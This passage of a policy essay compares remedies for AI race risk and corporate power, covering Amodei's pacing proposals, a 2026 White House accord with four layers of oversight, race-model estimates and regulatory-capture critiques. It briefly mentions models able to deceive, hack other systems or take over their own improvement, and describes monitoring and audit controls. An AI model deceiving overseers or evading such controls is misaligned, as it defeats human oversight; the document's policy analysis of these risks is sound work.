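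In 2023, he thought a pause made little sense because models then were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently on their own. Studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can now see what goes wrong by studying current models, so he thinks an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk. This partially answers Yudkowsky and Soares, who doubt that lessons from current models will apply to superintelligence.

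Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators access similar to its employees'.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to how fast AI may advance without checks.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, including China.

Anthropic committed to the first step. Amodei wrote that some forms of the second step were "legally challenging" and would need government support, as Felstead's analysis of pausing agreements would suggest. Sam Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably.

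The White House acted on 29 September, but it asked for less. President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence together with leaders of five AI developers (Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI) and the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and prevents them from hacking other systems.
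2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees all of this.

The accord is voluntary and sets no penalties and no limit on speed. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the companies had already adopted several of the practices. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. OpenAI launched a range of more independent AI products the same day.

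Good audits could still reduce misalignment risk by catching faults that a hurried company would miss. But safety work alone has a limited effect in Gan's model. If every company raised the share of computing power it spent on safety from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%. Some of the benefit would be lost because safer research would tempt companies to speed up and move computing power from customers to research. With the same safety spending and a common rule on pace, the chance would be 4%. Gan doesn't model how well auditors detect faults, so the accord could work better or worse than these figures suggest.

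The accord does little to limit corporate power. The companies choose their own auditors, and the accord doesn't require them to publish the audit results. The final layer of control is a committee of each company's own directors.

The events of 2026 also bear on the prediction in *The Suicide Region* that a limited disaster would not slow the race by itself, because it would leave the advantage of going first unchanged. It might even speed up a company that considers itself safer than its rival. In the example, if a disaster would mean a loss of 500 and a company puts its own chance of disaster at 20% and its rival's at 30%, its advantage from going first rises from 70 to 120. If the loss would be 5,000, the advantage rises to 570.

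The prediction has been partly right. OpenAI and Anthropic both delayed some training after the attack, which the model gives no reason to expect. But the companies and the government have not agreed on any limit that would change what the winner gains. In November, Amodei proposed a five-part law that included a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. But he considers stopping development neither feasible nor desirable.

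### Would slower development protect the leaders?

Critics of these proposals accuse the leading companies of regulatory capture, or shaping regulation to serve themselves. The policy analyst Adam Thierer called it outrageous for America's two leading laboratories to seek limits on everyone else, and doubted that such limits would restrain China. Stokel-Walker (2026) points out in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* that the warnings come just as cheaper Chinese models are reducing the American companies' commercial advantage.

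Karpf accepts that Amodei is sincere but argues that each part of Amodei's plan benefits Anthropic, since the law would require its rivals to adopt tests and audits that it already has. He also doubts that outside evaluators will stay independent. If they sit beside Anthropic's employees and earn a fifth as much, he expects them to eventually apply for jobs there. Bank supervisors, whom Amodei cites as a precedent, work inside banks because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines.

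Thierer and Karpf both distrust the companies, but Thierer objects to a global gatekeeper for AI, while Karpf wants more government, with regulators who enforce the law aggressively and hold companies liable for harm. Karpf's criticism is therefore an argument against letting companies write the rules, and it doesn't weaken the case for having rules.

Defenders of the letter, including Vie McCoy, reply that it asks the government for something no company can do alone. McCoy was answering critics who said the signatories could simply stop working. Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst, compared the letter to preparing for a storm that has a 50% chance of arriving. The AI Daily Brief said that the critics also had a point, and that people senior enough to run these companies could have proposed a date or a first draft of the criteria.

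Whether a rule would entrench anyone depends on how it works, not on the motives behind it. If every developer had to spend $50 million a year on audits, a company with $50 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.1% of it, while a company with $100 million would spend half. If the requirement applied only to developers of the most capable models, the smaller company would pay nothing until it tried to build one.

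Limits on pace can hurt the leading company. If nobody may pass a set level of capability before a fixed date a year away, a rival six months behind has time to catch up. A rule that instead made each company wait a year after reaching that level would preserve the leader's six months. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which suggests he would prefer the second kind of rule.

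Limiting the pace of AI development until a fixed date would weaken the leading company's position, as critics of corporate power would like. But it would also leave several companies close together when the limit ended, and a small lead makes the race more dangerous in Armstrong and colleagues' model. Letting the leader keep its advantage would avoid that danger but would protect the most powerful company. A government could reduce the conflict between these two concerns by combining a limit on pace with a heavy tax on the winner's profits, which would make it less valuable to be first or stay first.

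### The remedies compared

| Remedy | Effect on misalignment risk | Effect on corporate power | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability with compulsory insurance | Lower, if developers can really be made to pay | Somewhat lower, unless premiums drive out small developers | Helps both, but misalignment more |
| A heavy tax on the winner's profits | Lower, if money is what developers are racing for | Lower | Helps both |
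| A common rule on pace | Lower, if researchers can use the extra time | Little change, or higher if the rule protects the leader's position | Mainly helps with misalignment |
| Voluntary audits, as in the accord | Somewhat lower | Little change | Mainly helps with misalignment |
| Agreements between companies | Lower, if the companies keep them | Higher, if the companies also use them to avoid competing | Trades one against the other |
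| A patient public developer | Lower, if it stays patient | Lower, but the state gains power | Helps both, at the risk of unchecked state power |
| Breaking up the largest companies | Probably higher, if it adds close rivals to the race | Lower | Trades one against the other |
| Solving alignment in the narrow sense | Much lower | Little change, or higher | Helps with misalignment, and may worsen corporate power |
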